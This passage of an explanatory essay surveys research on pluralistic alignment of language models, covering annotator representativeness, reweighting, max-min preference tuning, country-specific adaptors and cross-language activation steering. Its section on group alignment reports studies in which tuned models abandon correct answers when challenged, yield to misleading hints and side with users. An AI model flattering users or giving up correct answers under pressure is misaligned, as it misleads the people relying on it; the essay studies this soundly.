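The distributional model is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks once sees only one view. It would also produce harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and it is unclear which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

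A model can also match a whole population's opinions while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right.

Developers can train for Overton pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to combine their contributions. Few studies of this kind qualified for comparison in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, and those that did checked coverage only for a population as a whole, not for particular countries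 or social groups.

### Why should annotators be representative?

Coyne argues that the answer depends on what annotators are for, and distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may be there to apply the company's judgement to more cases than its staff have time for. In that case, a representative pool has no value, and the company should pick people who think as it does. OpenAI's screening of annotators for InstructGPT fits this role.

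Annotators may instead provide evidence. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive, its annotators should mirror that community, as in an opinion poll. If it wants to know whether an answer is harmful, a variety of experience matters more than exact proportions, because people in a small minority may notice harms that others miss. For a question about medication doses, it needs annotators with relevant expertise.

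The third role is authority, in which annotators decide how the model should behave, as a "mini-legislature". Because nobody elected them, their claim to decide depends on their being a random, representative sample and on the company accepting their decisions. Coyne assigns political controversies to this role because reasonable people disagree about them and the public has a stake in the outcome. Removing annotators who disagree with the company's staff would defeat the purpose. A company that advertised a representative panel but kept control of the results would shift responsibility onto people without real power.

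This is a good argument for a representative pool, but not necessarily for a wider range of answers. Legislatures usually decide by majority, and a model tuned to the majority's choice could leave out everyone else's views. Authority over a global product is also hard to establish, since a random sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide what a chatbot tells Indians about Indian politics.

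### Changing the pool or its weights

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people from under-represented groups, or to give their judgements more weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the annotators

If country A supplies 90% of the annotators and country B supplies 10%, weighting the two countries equally gives each judgement from B a weight of 5 and each one from A a weight of 0.56. One person from B then counts as much as nine from A, so a few careless annotators in B could change the result.

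Rebalancing doesn't restore the spread of opinion, as the earlier example with two countries showed. It also can't recover a view that none of the candidate answers expressed, which is why Community Alignment varied the candidates. If every group gets equal weight, dividing one group into two increases its influence even though no one has changed their mind.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a form of preference tuning named after the max-min rule, which picks the option that is best for whoever does worst. Sorensen and colleagues link the rule to the philosopher John Rawls. In general terms, a developer could apply it to preference tuning like this:

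1. Record which group each annotator belongs to, or infer groups from their choices.
2. Train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons.
3. Find the group that the language model currently serves worst, according to these reward models.
4. Tune the language model to raise that group's score, and repeat as the worst-off group changes.

The following scores are invented.

| Answer on immigration | Group A | Group B | Average, 80% A and 20% B | Average, half each | Lower of the two scores |
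|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for more | 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Balanced account | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Case for fewer | 1 | 7 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1 |

The case for more immigration has the highest average with either set of weights, so even weighting the groups equally doesn't help B. The max-min rule selects the balanced account, but this lowers A's score from 10 to 6.

A developer can also choose a compromise between the average and the max-min rule. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula in which a number α sets how much inequality matters:

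welfare = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

At α = 0, this is the ordinary average, and as α grows, the result moves toward the lowest score. With 80% of people in A, the case for more immigration gets 6.8 at α = 2, which is still higher than the balanced account's 6. At α = 3, it gets 5.8, which is lower than the balanced account's score.

Different groups' scores may not be comparable. Reward models learn only the differences between scores within a group, so adding eight points to all of B's scores would leave B's predicted choices unchanged. A would then score lower than B on every answer, so the max-min rule would pick the answer arguing for more immigration. Someone has to decide how to compare the groups' satisfaction before the method can protect either of them. The rule also ignores group size, so a tiny group could determine the answer for everyone.

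### A separate version for each country

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for steering models towards the values of particular countries. The researchers used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples in 92 countries, instead of recruiting annotators. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only questions about how people should live or what they should pursue. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. For example, the answers of someone who valued family above work might become a request about moving away for a better job, with the preferred reply advising against it. The dataset contains about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

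The researchers used DPO to train five adaptors for Llama 3.1 8B, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An adaptor is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the scores with a separate international survey of managers. The average distance from India's profile fell by 27.7%, from 1.30 to 0.94 points. Japan had the smallest improvement, at 15.7%. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the distance by 1.4% to 6.3%.

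Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows the estimated probability that they picked the PLURAL version.

| Country | Against the original model | Against a model trained on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72% | 62% |
| Brazil | 58% (not significant) | 52% (not significant) |
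| Japan | 71% | Not tested |

The Community Alignment models were trained on more comparisons than the PLURAL models, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result in India. PRISM had only nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, which was too few for this test.

The evaluators chose the reply that was more typical of their country's values, which may differ from the one they would want, so these results don't show that people would rather use the adapted models. They also saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the adapted models' advantage is probably smaller on ordinary requests. The evaluators in India and Brazil were mostly young men.

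The five adapted models remained far more alike than the countries. They differed from one another by 0.089 points on average, which is 18% of the 0.494 points between the countries. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as preference tuning compressing diversity. But all five versions started from the same model, so training created the differences between them, and there may not have been enough of it. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies fits that explanation, since it produced 23% of the difference between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

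Each adaptor also learned from all 100 of its country's respondents together. The dataset preserves much of their disagreement, but a model trained towards a national average may not show an Indian user how much Indians disagree.

### Evening out answers across languages

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to reduce political differences between languages without retraining the model. They changed its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, in four steps:

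1. Give the model pairs of opposing political statements in each language and record its activations.
2. Rotate each language's activations to line up with the English ones, so that the same political idea has a similar representation in every language.
3. Find the average direction from politically slanted activations to neutral ones.
4. Push the activations in that direction as the model writes.

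The push is stronger when the model is more confident about the next token:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and 1 when it considers every token equally likely. (The published formula for the last step subtracts the direction towards neutral, which would push the model the wrong way, so it probably contains a sign error.)

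The researchers tested the method on two models with about seven billion parameters, using the Political Compass Test. The table gives average scores in some of the 32 languages. Negative scores are left-wing or libertarian, and positive ones are right-wing or authoritarian.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
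| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

The gap between Zulu and Portuguese shrank from 5.1 to 1.7 points. Scores in the other languages also fell to between 30% and 45% of their original size. The answers may have become more moderate, but vaguer answers might also lower the scores, which depend on how confidently a classifier detects agreement or disagreement. Nadeem and colleagues checked the answers' quality only automatically, so it is unclear whether speakers of these languages would find them more balanced.

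Even if the method works as intended, it makes answers in different languages more alike without necessarily widening their range. A Zulu speaker and a Portuguese speaker might get fairer answers without seeing more positions. The researchers acknowledge that using English as the reference could also carry over assumptions from English text. Among Western languages, ordinary preference tuning may be enough to correct a shared lean, since Weeber and colleagues' English training data moved answers almost equally in all five languages.

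### What else changes when a model is tuned to a group

Tuning a model to match a group's opinions might also teach it to tell users what they want to hear. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* with four small open models and 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They rewrote Pew survey questions as chat messages and treated each group's most common answer as the preferred one. For each model and group, they tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and naming the group in the prompt, which made 156 combinations of model, group and method.

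On about 265 new questions, models favoured the group's most common answer 40% of the time, averaged over all models and groups. This rose to 41% with the prompt, 45% with supervised fine-tuning and 47% with DPO.

The study measured sycophancy in three ways. In the first, the user hinted at a wrong answer to a factual question or doubted the right one. In the second, the user challenged the model's answer whether or not it was correct. In the third, models responded to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and an automated grader rated how far the responses took the poster's side. The table shows averages over the four models, calculated from the study's detailed results.

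| Group | Match before tuning | Match after DPO | Correct answers abandoned when challenged, after DPO | Accuracy lost to misleading hints, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 10% | 4.3 points |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 13% | 5.7 points |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 13% | 4.3 points |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 12% | 3.9 points |

The same amount of training helped some groups much more than others, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from about 6 to 12 percentage points. Sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. Compared with the original models, all four Democratic versions abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged. On the Reddit posts, three of the Democratic versions became more affirming, while all four Republican versions became less so. Averaging these changes into a single score would hide at least half of the change.

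Some of these changes may reflect differences in opinion rather than in flattery. One writer had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital. A Democratic version told him he was not the bad guy, while a Republican one brought up workplace policies. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers differed, so the models may have learned different views on the subject.

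The factual questions contained no demographic information, and the researchers removed most Reddit posts that revealed the writer's group. The experiment therefore shows how tuning changes a model's general behaviour, but not whether a Republican version flatters Republicans in particular.

DPO improved the match more than supervised fine-tuning in 83% of comparisons and usually changed the models' style less. For example, every version trained with supervised fine-tuning became much more direct. But both methods discard disagreement within a group. If 45% of Republicans chose one option and 40% chose another, both methods always trained the model to favor the first. Tuning a model to represent a group can therefore narrow the range of views it presents from that group.

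### Stereotypes and separate audiences

A model tuned to a country's average may treat everyone there as if they held the average view. One of the Japanese evaluators in the PLURAL study wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression and diversity. A model tuned to Japan's average might suit this person worse than the original model would.

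Real survey answers may be a better guide than a model's assumptions about a nationality. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two sets of 5,000 comparisons, one based on Indian survey answers and the other on invented Indian characters. The survey-based set reduced the distance from India's profile by 18.1%, and the other by 7.0%. Using survey answers makes caricature less likely but doesn't help people who differ from their country's average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends also testing models on questions where groups mostly agree, because a model that gives those groups different answers is inventing a difference.

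Accurate representation can also conflict with other aims, such as gender equality. Some survey respondents said that men should have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL reproduces their view. But the adapted models' scores for gender equality barely changed on average, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the shift. Agarwal and colleagues leave open when a model should express such values, but warn that ignoring national tendencies altogether would erase real cultural differences.

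Group-specific models could also separate audiences. If Democrats and Republicans each used a version tuned to their own side, they would read different accounts of the same dispute and might see fewer opposing arguments. The hospital visit example suggests they could also get different advice on private matters.

Defenders of group-specific models can reply that people already choose newspapers that share their outlook, and that users could still ask for the other side. But asking only helps if the model can still present the other side well, an ability that one-sided training damaged in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. A safer model might describe the main positions by default and adopt a group's perspective only when asked, so that users know when they are reading one side's view. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues studied how people's opinions change as they use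 group-specific models over time, so the size of this risk is unknown.
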